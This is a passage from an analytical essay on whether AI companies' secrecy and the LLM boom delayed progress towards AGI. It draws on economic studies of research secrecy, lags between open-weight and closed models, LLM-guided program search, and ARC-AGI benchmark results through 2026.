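OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model solved 74 per cent of the problems in a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train models on that reasoning.

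DeepSeek published R1 four months later. It scored 80 per cent on the same exam, and 71.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science on which o1 had scored 77. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model was trained. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next it had the model produce many answers, kept the good ones, and trained on those along with examples of other tasks such as writing. A second round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less harmful, and improved its reasoning further.

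The delay may have been longer than four months, because OpenAI had the method before it announced the model. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI was working on a system called Q*, which could do some school mathematics. Reuters later linked Q* to the project that became o1. If the method already worked in November 2023, DeepSeek published its version 14 months later. R1's test scores may also overstate its ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

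But DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed its reasoning model, so it might have built one without that example. Other companies may have reproduced OpenAI's approach faster than DeepSeek did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports, from word of mouth, that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

Epoch AI compares the effect of OpenAI's announcement to that of the first four-minute mile, which other runners matched once they knew someone had done it. Something similar happened with AlphaFold 2. DeepMind showed its results in late 2020 but described the design only in outline. Seven months later, a small academic team published a rival, RoseTTAFold, which scored 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90. DeepMind published its full method the same day, so nobody knows how long the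 academics would have taken to close the gap.

All these researchers knew there was something to find. But if a company discovers a useful trick and doesn't announce it, outsiders have no particular reason to look for it.

### The lag of open-weight models

A broader measure is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated this gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For the best open-weight model available each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

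More recent estimates for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months in August. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap depends on the test, at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot practise on.

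Secrecy slows a whole field when a researcher in one organisation needs a result that another organisation is hiding. A constant delay in sharing results does not by itself slow the field, because outsiders who learn every result six months late can still advance as fast as insiders.

Suppose each step towards AGI takes w months of work once the previous step is available, a secret takes h months to get out, and a fraction f of steps depend on a secret from another organisation. The efficiency that remains is then

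q = w/(w + fh)

If a step takes a year and half of the steps depend on someone else's secret, a four-month lag reduces q to 0.86, a loss of 14 per cent. A ten-month lag reduces it to 0.71, close to the 0.7 in the earlier delay estimates. The values of w (one year) and f (one half) are guesses, and the formula omits some of the harmful effects of secrecy.

Secrecy can slow discovery by leading companies to duplicate work. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment. Some of those experiments presumably repeat ones that OpenAI or Anthropic has already done.

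The lag also covers only abilities that open models eventually match, by whatever method. If a company finds an idea that doesn't help its product and never mentions it, the idea may be lost, even if it would have been useful for program search. Companies with many researchers and chips keep the lag short. A student who can't afford to repeat those companies' experiments may be much further behind, or may give up. Closed companies are further ahead than the index shows, because they do not always release their best models.

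In other respects, the lag overstates how much secrecy slows discovery. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that difference must account for some of the lag. Epoch AI notes that a developer who knew a new model's methods on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. By that estimate, most of a four-month lag would remain even if the closed companies published everything.

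Leaks and job moves also spread methods between closed companies. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic still knows how o1 works, and researchers at different companies talk to one another. People inside these companies therefore learn one another's methods in less time than open-weight models take to catch up.

Developers can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, about 25 times as much as DeepSeek used to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models. Distillation makes secrecy less of a barrier, because a developer can obtain an ability without knowing how the rival produced it. But the developer learns little about the method, so it can catch up in test scores long before it catches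 up in understanding.

### Genes, mice and wartime patents

Nobody can rerun the past few years of AI with open publication, but economists have found cases in other sciences where a restriction applied to some discoveries and not to similar ones.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project put its results in the public domain. Celera, a private company, finished a draft in 2001 and charged for commercial use of any gene that the public project had not yet sequenced. The restriction covered 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of the total, and ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it in 2002 or 2003.

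By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in 2001. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests using 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. Some of this difference arose because the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first. Williams therefore also looked at what happened to each gene when its restriction ended, and compared genes freed in 2002 with genes freed in 2003, two groups that had attracted similar interest beforehand. Williams estimated overall that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

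Scientists soon published about as much each year on the genes freed in 2003 as on those freed in 2002, but their knowledge of the later group did not catch up. The data are consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year's research. The simple model of delay also assumes that researchers never make up lost time.

Celera was much more open than today's AI companies. Anyone could look at its data, academics could use it free for non-commercial research, and everyone knew that the restrictions would end by 2003. Complete secrecy should do more harm than Celera's restrictions did. But someone who doesn't know OpenAI's training method can often use another, whereas a particular gene has no substitute. Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may also have studied other genes instead, in which case science as a whole lost less than the comparison suggests.

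Celera may even have sped up the science overall. After it entered the race, the public project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003, and Williams cites observers who credit Celera with the change. OpenAI's defenders could make a similar argument about ChatGPT's effect on Google.

In the second case, DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice for research and demanded expensive licences even from academics. In 1998 and 1999 it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to give academics free access under a simple licence. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used the agreements as a natural experiment. They compared how often scientists cited the papers that had introduced these mice, before and after the change, with citations of papers on mice that the agreements did not affect.

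One of the researchers, Aghion (2016), says in a lecture in *Économie de la science* that the sample contained 130 affected papers and 2,041 others. Citations of the affected papers rose by 22 per cent relative to the others in the first three years and by 43 per cent in the next three. This means the restrictions had kept citations 18 to 30 per cent below their level with free access, which is close to Williams's result for genes. However, the estimate for one of the two techniques is based on only 28 papers.

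Restricting access to a mouse is more like withholding a model's weights than keeping a training method secret, because scientists could read how DuPont's techniques worked but needed the company's permission to use them. The study is therefore good evidence about the value of open-weight models, but weaker evidence about what researchers lose when OpenAI doesn't explain how it trained o1.

The closest match to secret methods comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office issued secrecy orders for more than 11,000 patent applications in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared secret patents from each year with ordinary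 patents of the same year and technical class.

Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Most of the missing citations were from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and the difference then faded. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions rather than a permanent loss of knowledge. But across all secret patents there was no detectable effect, possibly because government contractors could ask permission to show their inventions to military suppliers.

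The wartime orders hid inventions far more effectively than AI companies hide their methods. Gross found that new technical words from secret patents began to spread through books only after 1945. The orders also stopped firms from selling their inventions, which discouraged further development. OpenAI, by contrast, sells access to its models, so rivals can at least see what the models do. Both differences suggest that secrecy in AI does less harm than the wartime orders did.

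### Whether secrecy protects variety

Chollet blames OpenAI both for secrecy and for drawing everyone into one approach. But open publication can also draw people into one approach, and if it does, secrecy would have reduced some of that harm.

In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to show that scientists who share all their results can settle too early on the wrong answer. Suppose three researchers know that method A succeeds half the time and that a new method, B, succeeds either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. The true figure is 60, and the researchers think it very slightly more likely than 40. Each tries B five times and drops it if most of the attempts he or she knows about have failed.

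If they share their results, all three judge B on the same 15 attempts. There is a 21 per cent chance that most of these fail through bad luck, and then everyone goes back to A. Nobody tries B again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If they work separately, each has a 32 per cent chance of giving up on B, but the chance that all three do so is only 3 per cent. Anyone who continues collects more evidence and can later persuade the others.

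Sharing makes each researcher more likely to be right after the first round, but it also means that if one is wrong, they all are. This danger shrinks as the group grows. With ten researchers who share everything, the chance that they all abandon B after the first round is 6 per cent. Other philosophers later found that Zollman's effect appears mainly when few people work on a hard problem with little data. Those conditions don't hold in LLM research, but they may hold for an alternative that only a handful of people have tried.

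Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested the effect of sharing in a two-week programming contest on a problem in computational biology. They divided 733 people into matched groups with different rules for sharing solutions. They matched people by skill and assigned them to the rules at random, according to *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation* (2014), Joho the Blog's notes on a talk about the experiment. In one group, competitors could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest. In another, they saw them only at the end, and a third group worked under a mixture of the two.

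The Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials, reports that scores in the open group rose smoothly and eventually clustered near the maximum, but that people tried fewer approaches. The closed rules led to more entrants, more effort and a wider variety of approaches, though the Lab also reports that a good deal of the effort went into inferior ones. Secrecy was better for exploring, while openness helped people more when they were improving a solution they already had.

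The Innovation Growth Lab concludes that early sharing is likely to be more useful when an effective solution is already known, and that sharing only at the end could work better when none is known. Chollet believes that the main idea behind AGI is still missing. If he is right, secrecy could have helped. In the earlier formula, with λ = 0.5, secrecy would offset a 30 per cent loss of efficiency if it doubled the number of people working on alternatives.

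Secrecy probably didn't lead researchers to try more varied approaches, because AI companies hide their methods but advertise their results. In Zollman's model, researchers converge on a method when they see it succeeding, and OpenAI publicized o1's scores. Other companies then had a strong reason to work on reasoning models, but they wasted effort repeating some of OpenAI's experiments because its methods were secret.

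The mouse study also suggests that openness can increase variety. Aghion reports that after DuPont relaxed its terms, citations by papers with keywords new to research on a given mouse rose by 26 per cent, while citations by papers with only familiar keywords did not change significantly. Most of the growth came from senior authors who had not cited the original paper before. In the 2016 version, Murray and colleagues also found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new kinds of mice, so weaker control had not discouraged inventors.

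The two results are compatible because they involved sharing different things. Competitors in the programming contest all wanted the highest score on the same problem, so they copied the best solution. The mice were tools with many uses, and cheaper access let new people pursue their own questions. Open weights are more like the mice. Someone who thinks AGI requires program search can use an open-weight LLM to guide the search without adopting its developer's goals.

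Thousands of people might use a published training method to build slightly better LLMs, or someone might apply it to a quite different kind of system. Secrecy about methods could therefore increase or reduce variety in AI research, while withholding weights is more likely to reduce it.

### A plausible range

For research that builds directly on hidden work, an estimated loss of up to 30 per cent is defensible. The studies of genes and mice both support losses of roughly 20 to 30 per cent, and the calculation from the lag of open-weight models gives 14 to 29 per cent. The loss could also be close to zero, because Gross found no effect across all secret patents and AI companies seem to learn one another's methods quickly.

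Secrecy should slow work on alternatives to LLMs less, because developers can get most of what they need from published papers, ordinary software and open-weight models. If half of the useful knowledge were hidden, which is probably an overestimate, a 30 per cent loss would become 15 per cent. A range of 0 to 15 per cent is therefore more reasonable for alternatives than the 30 per cent in the earlier estimates.

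The table shows how this changes the delay after four years, with λ = 0.5 as before. The columns compare the effort going into alternatives with what it would have been without the boom.

| Loss from secrecy | 40% of the effort | The same effort | Twice the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | 2 weeks |
| 15% | 1.9 years | 7 months | Gain of 10 months |
| None | 1.5 years | No delay | Gain of 1.7 years |

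The middle column gives the effect of secrecy alone. At a loss of 15 per cent, secrecy would have to last 33 years to delay AGI by five years. Even at 30 per cent, it would have to last nearly 17 years.

These averages could be badly wrong for a single important idea. If Google had kept the transformer to itself in 2017, the loss to everyone else might have been far greater than 30 per cent, and a study of 1,682 genes would not have predicted that. Developers of alternatives to large language models can be secretive too. If Sutskever's company has found the missing idea, for example, other researchers may not learn that it exists until the company releases a product.

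## Language models as parts of reasoning and hybrid systems

In the 2024 interview, Chollet described the idea he considers missing as a hybrid system, with program search on the outside and neural networks inside it. The search assembles a program one step at a time. One network predicts the most likely next step, so that the search does not have to try every combination. Another estimates from the unfinished program whether to continue or to back up and try something else. Given two or three examples of a new task, the system would build a program for it on the spot, using a store of knowledge and ready-made parts.

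Whether LLMs delayed AGI depends a good deal on whether they can serve as those networks. If they can, the boom produced something Chollet's own design needs, and calling LLMs an off-ramp is much harder to justify.

In June 2024 Chollet called this reasoning layer "the hard part". Patel's optimistic friends expected developers to add it to LLMs within a couple of years, using "some kind of RL setup" (reinforcement learning) that rewarded lines of reasoning ending in correct answers. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024.

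The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Chollet regarded program search and LLMs as opposite ends of one spectrum. Program search draws on a couple of hundred simple operations and links them into long chains, while an LLM holds millions of small procedures but combines only a few at a time. He expected the best results somewhere in between, and he said that a high-scoring system would probably have to use LLMs, but he doubted that anyone could easily build the rest of it.

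### Thousands of guesses and a checker

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, started work on the ARC puzzles a few days before Patel recorded the interview, because a colleague thought that LLMs could surely do better. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes the method, which took six days to develop:

1. Show GPT-4o a puzzle as an image and as text, along with worked examples of careful reasoning about other puzzles.
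2. Ask it to work out the rule and write a short Python program that applies it. Do this about 5,000 times.
3. Run every program on the puzzle's example grids. Take the 12 most promising failures, show GPT-4o what each one got wrong, and collect about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. Discard every program that fails an example. Let the rest vote on the answer, and submit the three most popular.

The method solved 50 per cent of a sample of the public test puzzles. When GPT-4o simply answered the puzzles, it solved 9 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). (ARC Prize is the organisation that runs Chollet and Knoop's contest.)

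A weak guesser can do this well because it needs to be right only once. If each program has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k programs is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance that one program is right (p) | 1 program | 100 programs | 5,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 39% |
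| 1 in 10 billion | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.00005% |

The last row shows p for blind search if only one of the ten billion five-step chains that can be built from 100 operations is correct. GPT-4o was a poor puzzle solver, but it raised p from roughly that value to those in the rows above. Blind search would have almost no chance of finding the answer in 5,000 guesses. The checker was needed to tell which of GPT-4o's 5,000 guesses to submit.

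Greenblatt found that each doubling of k added about 3 percentage points to the success rate. If every puzzle were equally hard, the rate would rise steeply over a few doublings. The steady gain would fit puzzles that vary enormously in difficulty, with each doubling bringing another 3 per cent of them within reach. Improving by guessing therefore takes many more programs, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70 per cent would take about two million per puzzle.

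Having GPT-4o revise its failed programs was a much more efficient way to improve the score than generating more programs. Revision raised the score from 37 to 50 per cent, and Greenblatt calculated that his best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50 per cent without it.

The quality of the check matters as much as the quality of the guesses, because a wrong program can fit three examples by luck. Suppose one program in 1,000 is right and one in 5,000 is wrong but passes. Five out of six passing programs are right. If instead one in 200 is wrong but passes, only one in six of the passing programs is right, and drawing more programs doesn't change that proportion.

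Greenblatt thought the result refuted Chollet's view that an LLM learns nothing while answering. He argued that picking the best of 6,000 random programs would achieve nothing, so GPT-4o must have learned something about each puzzle from its examples. He added that this learning was far weaker than a person's, or he would not have needed thousands of attempts.

GPT-4o deserves only part of the credit for this result, because a person studied the test and designed the procedure. The score is therefore weaker evidence of the model's intelligence than it appears. Brute-force search without AI could also solve about half of the ARC puzzles, according to ARC Prize. But who deserves the credit hardly matters to the delay claim, because Chollet wanted program search guided by a neural network, and one person built a crude version in six days using an LLM that anyone could rent.

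### Evolving programs

Jeremy Berman took the idea further with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, citing Greenblatt's result as his inspiration in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. He added a genetic algorithm, which kept the better programs and produced new ones from them. His system reached 53 per cent, the highest score before o3, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

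Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, applies the same principle to open problems in mathematics and computing. The user provides a starting program and a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve stores the programs it has tried with their scores. It puts some of the high-scoring ones into a prompt, and a Gemini model proposes changes. AlphaEvolve then scores the new versions with the user's function and adds the best of them to the store.

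One result was a way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and nobody had found a better general method for such matrices in more than 50 years.

Genetic algorithms are one of the older ideas that Chollet considers neglected. A major difficulty with evolving ordinary computer code has always been that a random change to a working program usually breaks it. An LLM makes changes that a programmer might plausibly try, so a much larger share of the changed programs run. DeepMind's own tests support combining the two, since AlphaEvolve did worse when the researchers removed the evolution and also when they used only a small LLM.

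In this case, LLMs revived a neglected alternative. For decades, nobody had found a good source of mutations that worked on programs of this length, although someone could have done so without LLMs.

### Searching for proofs

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, is even closer to Chollet's sketch. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Its neural network, which began as a language model trained on code and mathematics, suggests next steps in a proof and estimates how much work remains. A search procedure selects which suggestions to follow.

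The search descends from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi in 2017. At each position, AlphaZero explores the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + n(a))

P(a) is the probability that the network assigns to move a before the search, and Q(a) is how well the move has turned out so far in the search. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n(a) is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. At first the search mostly follows P(a), but it relies more on Q(a) as n(a) grows.

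The next line of a proof could be almost anything, whereas a chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves. AlphaProof's language model narrows the search to a short list of options. Mathematicians had written too few problems in Lean to train AlphaProof, so DeepMind used Gemini to translate about a million from ordinary language. AlphaProof trained on each proof it found that Lean accepted, which made it better at finding others.

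AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Their combined score was at the level of a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. Still, before Patel's friends had seen o1, AlphaProof was using a language model inside a search to prove theorems the way Chollet had said people do, with intuition about the shape of the proof and then a deliberate search for the steps.

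### How reasoning models learn

A reasoning model tries, checks and backtracks within one long text, with no separate search procedure around it. OpenAI kept o1's training secret, so DeepSeek's account of R1 is the better guide to how such a model learns.

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers with full working. A program marks them and gives each a reward r, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then calculates each answer's advantage:

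A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the words of an answer slightly more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two out of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, no answer is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

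The formula from Greenblatt's method therefore applies here too. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time has a 57 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. At 0.1 per cent the chance is less than 1 per cent, and a model that writes random text would in practice never receive a reward. Pretraining makes early successes frequent enough for reinforcement learning to start.

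The preview version of OpenAI's o1 solved 18 per cent of ARC Prize's unpublished puzzles, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-4o and 14 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It needed 70 hours for 400 public puzzles that took GPT-4o half an hour. In its first assessment of o1, ARC Prize concluded that OpenAI had moved from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning", and that AGI still needed new ideas.

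Three months later, o3 changed Chollet's assessment. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that LLMs had long been unable to recombine learned knowledge into a new program for a new task, and that OpenAI's o-series "fixes that". He called o3 a form of program search guided by deep learning, the approach he had described as the best path to AGI.

He also named two ways o3 differed from what he had meant. Its "programs" are instructions in ordinary language, so a computer can't run them to see whether they work, and another model has to judge them. It also relied on examples of reasoning that people had written, whereas AlphaZero learned without any.

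Within weeks, DeepSeek reduced the need for human examples. In one experiment in the R1 paper, it skipped the examples of reasoning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The model's score on the Olympiad qualifying exam rose from 16 to 71 per cent. The model still depended on human writing, because it had first learned to predict text, but it learned to reason at length without being shown how.

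Chollet admitted that he was speculating about how o3 worked, and a rough check against ARC Prize's figures suggests he may have overestimated how much it searched. In the cheaper test, o3 made six attempts per puzzle, and in the more expensive one it made 1,024. It wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both. The extra computing power therefore went into more attempts, not longer ones, and raised the score only from 75.7 to 87.5 per cent. Six long attempts per puzzle were enough for most of the score, so o3 needed far fewer guesses than Greenblatt's method did.

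That fits the optimists' forecast better than Chollet's. A fairly simple training method, applied to a pretrained LLM, produced most of the reasoning layer, and DeepSeek had its own version within months. But Chollet was right that more pretraining would not have produced that layer. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made by scaling up pretraining, scored only about 10 per cent on the same puzzles, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

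### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet designed his tests to expose what LLMs lack, so they are a reasonable place to look for signs that LLMs are an off-ramp. The table uses results from ARC Prize and The Decoder, along with IntuitionLabs' list of scores on the second version of the test. For the third version, the early scores come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and the latest from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

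| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| | o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% |
| | o3 (test version) | December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more attempts |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0% |
| | o3 | 2025 | 1–2% |
| | GPT-5.1 | Late 2025 | 17.6% |
| | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.5% |
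| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 81.2% |

On each version of ARC-AGI, LLMs' scores started near zero and then rose quickly. Scores on the first version stayed low for about five years, while scores on the second and third each passed 50 per cent in less than ten months. Even systems that fit within the contest's limits now score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with an offline system that scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24 per cent for the previous year's winner.

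If LLMs were an off-ramp, one would expect them to stay stuck on tests like these while other methods overtook them. They were stuck from 2020 until late 2024. If Chollet's tests measure progress towards AGI, and reasoning models ended the standstill, then the delay lasted at most those four and a half years, which is less than the low end of his range. Some of that time probably went into making LLMs good enough for reinforcement learning to work on them, which would make the delay shorter still. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, so there would have been almost nothing to reward in training.

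Chollet's side can answer that the scores exaggerate the systems' abilities. ARC Prize tested a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, reports that reasoning systems sometimes used the puzzles' colour code correctly without being told it. Their training data must have included ARC puzzles. Keeping the test puzzles unpublished stops a model from memorising their answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles.

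ARC-AGI-3 was partly a response to this problem, and debate over it mostly concerns the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep notes between moves, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100 per cent with such an adapter and 70.3 per cent without one, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with one and 49.8 per cent without.

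Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) is only partly right. OpenAI had already tried the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the gain, but tripling Sol's best ordinary score of 13.3 per cent on the public games gives only 40 per cent. The rest of the rise to 99.9 per cent must have come mainly from a better model. It also seems odd to treat memory of one's own reasoning as outside help, since people remember theirs while they play.

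The models' methods in these games are more relevant to Chollet's design than their scores. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that makes this process explicit. The LLM writes the game's rules as a program, and Schema runs the program against everything that has happened in the game so far. If a prediction fails, the LLM revises the program. Once the predictions hold, the LLM uses the program to plan its moves before making them in the game.

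Schema reached 99 per cent on the public games with two Claude models and 95 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3 per cent without it. Schema's totals are somewhat inflated because it reran its worst games with a stronger model and kept the better score. The LLM's hypotheses in Schema are programs that a computer can run and test against the game, which removes the main difference Chollet saw between o3 and his own proposal.

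### The mathematics of 2026

Research mathematics is a harder test of whether LLMs only retrieve what they have stored, because an open problem has no stored solution. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades.

Faisal reports that OpenAI also produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it.

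Then in November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

The first version was about 230 times longer than necessary, which suggests a lot of checked trial and error, though formal proofs are often long for more ordinary reasons. Either way, LLM-based systems were combining familiar pieces into something new, which Chollet said in 2024 that LLMs could hardly do at all. The ability came from the whole system, including reinforcement learning, many attempts and a proof checker, so it doesn't show that he was wrong about the LLMs of that time.

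According to Faisal, Chollet's own ARC Prize team said that the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. The team also said that AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalised them. Its next test, due in early 2027, will focus on tasks that require coming up with a new idea rather than applying known ones.

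### Tasks that a computer can check

Nearly all of these successes involve answers that a computer can check. Chollet based his main reply on this when he discussed the gains on ARC-AGI-2. Every system described here depends on some form of checking. Greenblatt used the example grids, AlphaEvolve uses a scoring function, AlphaProof uses Lean, and reasoning models use problems with known answers.

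This is a convincing account of where the gains came from, since the formula for A shows that training cannot work if nobody can say which answers are better. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had solved a famous conjecture but scored 7.8 per cent on games that ordinary people can finish. Whatever it had learned from mathematics had not carried over to the games, at least without the memory settings.

It is less convincing as proof that the models have not become better at learning new skills efficiently, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, and nobody had explained the games to either of them. Chollet could fairly object that Astra had far more practice beforehand, since his definition takes into account the experience a learner starts with. But this objection is difficult to test because nobody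 knows how to weigh an LLM's training against a person's childhood and evolutionary history.

The reply is also weaker evidence of delay than it seems. Chollet's preferred method, program search, needs a way to check whether a program fits the examples, so a system built without any LLMs would face the same shortage of feedback in history, management or fashion. Unless he has an alternative that learns without such feedback, the shortage limits the whole family of methods and doesn't result from choosing LLMs.

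### Guided search without language models

AlphaZero, which predates GPT-1, shows that guided search did not need LLMs. It combined search with a network that suggested moves and judged positions, and it learned entirely by playing against itself. Researchers had also begun to use guided search to write programs. DeepCoder, from Microsoft and Cambridge researchers in 2016, used a network to predict which operations a program would need. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues developed at MIT by 2020, added useful pieces of the programs it found to a growing library and trained a network to guide searches that used them.

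DreamCoder looks very similar to the design that Chollet was recommending in 2025. According to The Decoder, he planned a system that keeps an expanding library of reusable parts, uses a neural network to suggest promising candidates, and searches among those. If the essentials were in place by 2020, a well-funded DreamCoder might have got further by now, which is Chollet's best case that progress was lost.

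But these systems worked in narrow domains. AlphaZero was given the rules, chose from a short list of moves, and played games with a clear result. Even random play produced some wins, so it could learn from the start. Random attempts at a proof or a long computer program almost never succeed. DreamCoder avoided this difficulty by using small languages suited to each type of problem and by starting with easy tasks.

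A pretrained LLM gives the search a sensible starting point in almost any subject that people have written about. The early program-learning systems had nothing equivalent. A library built up from experience might eventually have served the same purpose, but building it would have meant rediscovering much of what people had already written down.

Symbolic search can find solutions that LLM-style systems miss. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined their program search, which contains no neural network, with the neural system that led the 2025 contest. The combined system scored 31.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with about 28 per cent for the neural system alone. This result supports Chollet's preference for hybrids that include LLMs or similar networks as one part.

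### Useful parts and fastest routes

Successful hybrid systems, however many there are, don't prove that LLMs were the fastest route to artificial general intelligence. Engineers in 2024 had very good LLMs and little else to guide a search, so LLMs may have been useful because they were available. Another kind of network might have worked as well or better after ten years of similar investment.

The dates are some further evidence that the boom wasn't necessary. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Sutskever, both then at OpenAI, were already using a small GPT-style model to suggest steps to a proof checker. AlphaProof's network was also much smaller than the leading chatbots. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers could probably have built the first hybrids and reasoning models without the rush of money and people that followed, and might have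 built them sooner if fewer people had been copying one another.

But this defence is narrower than the original claim. On this view, LLMs were a necessary or at least convenient step and only the frenzy around them caused delay, whereas Chollet called LLMs themselves an off-ramp. In his statement on o3, Chollet noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 that the company was researching AlphaZero-style search with language models. So at least one leading LLM developer was working on the combination Chollet wanted a year before he complained that everyone was doing variations of the same thing.

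In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) itself called reasoning systems a technology "on par with the invention of LLMs", though it maintained that AGI would require more new ideas. If that ranking is right, the field made two major advances between 2017 and 2024, and the second depended on the first.

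## What other approaches have achieved

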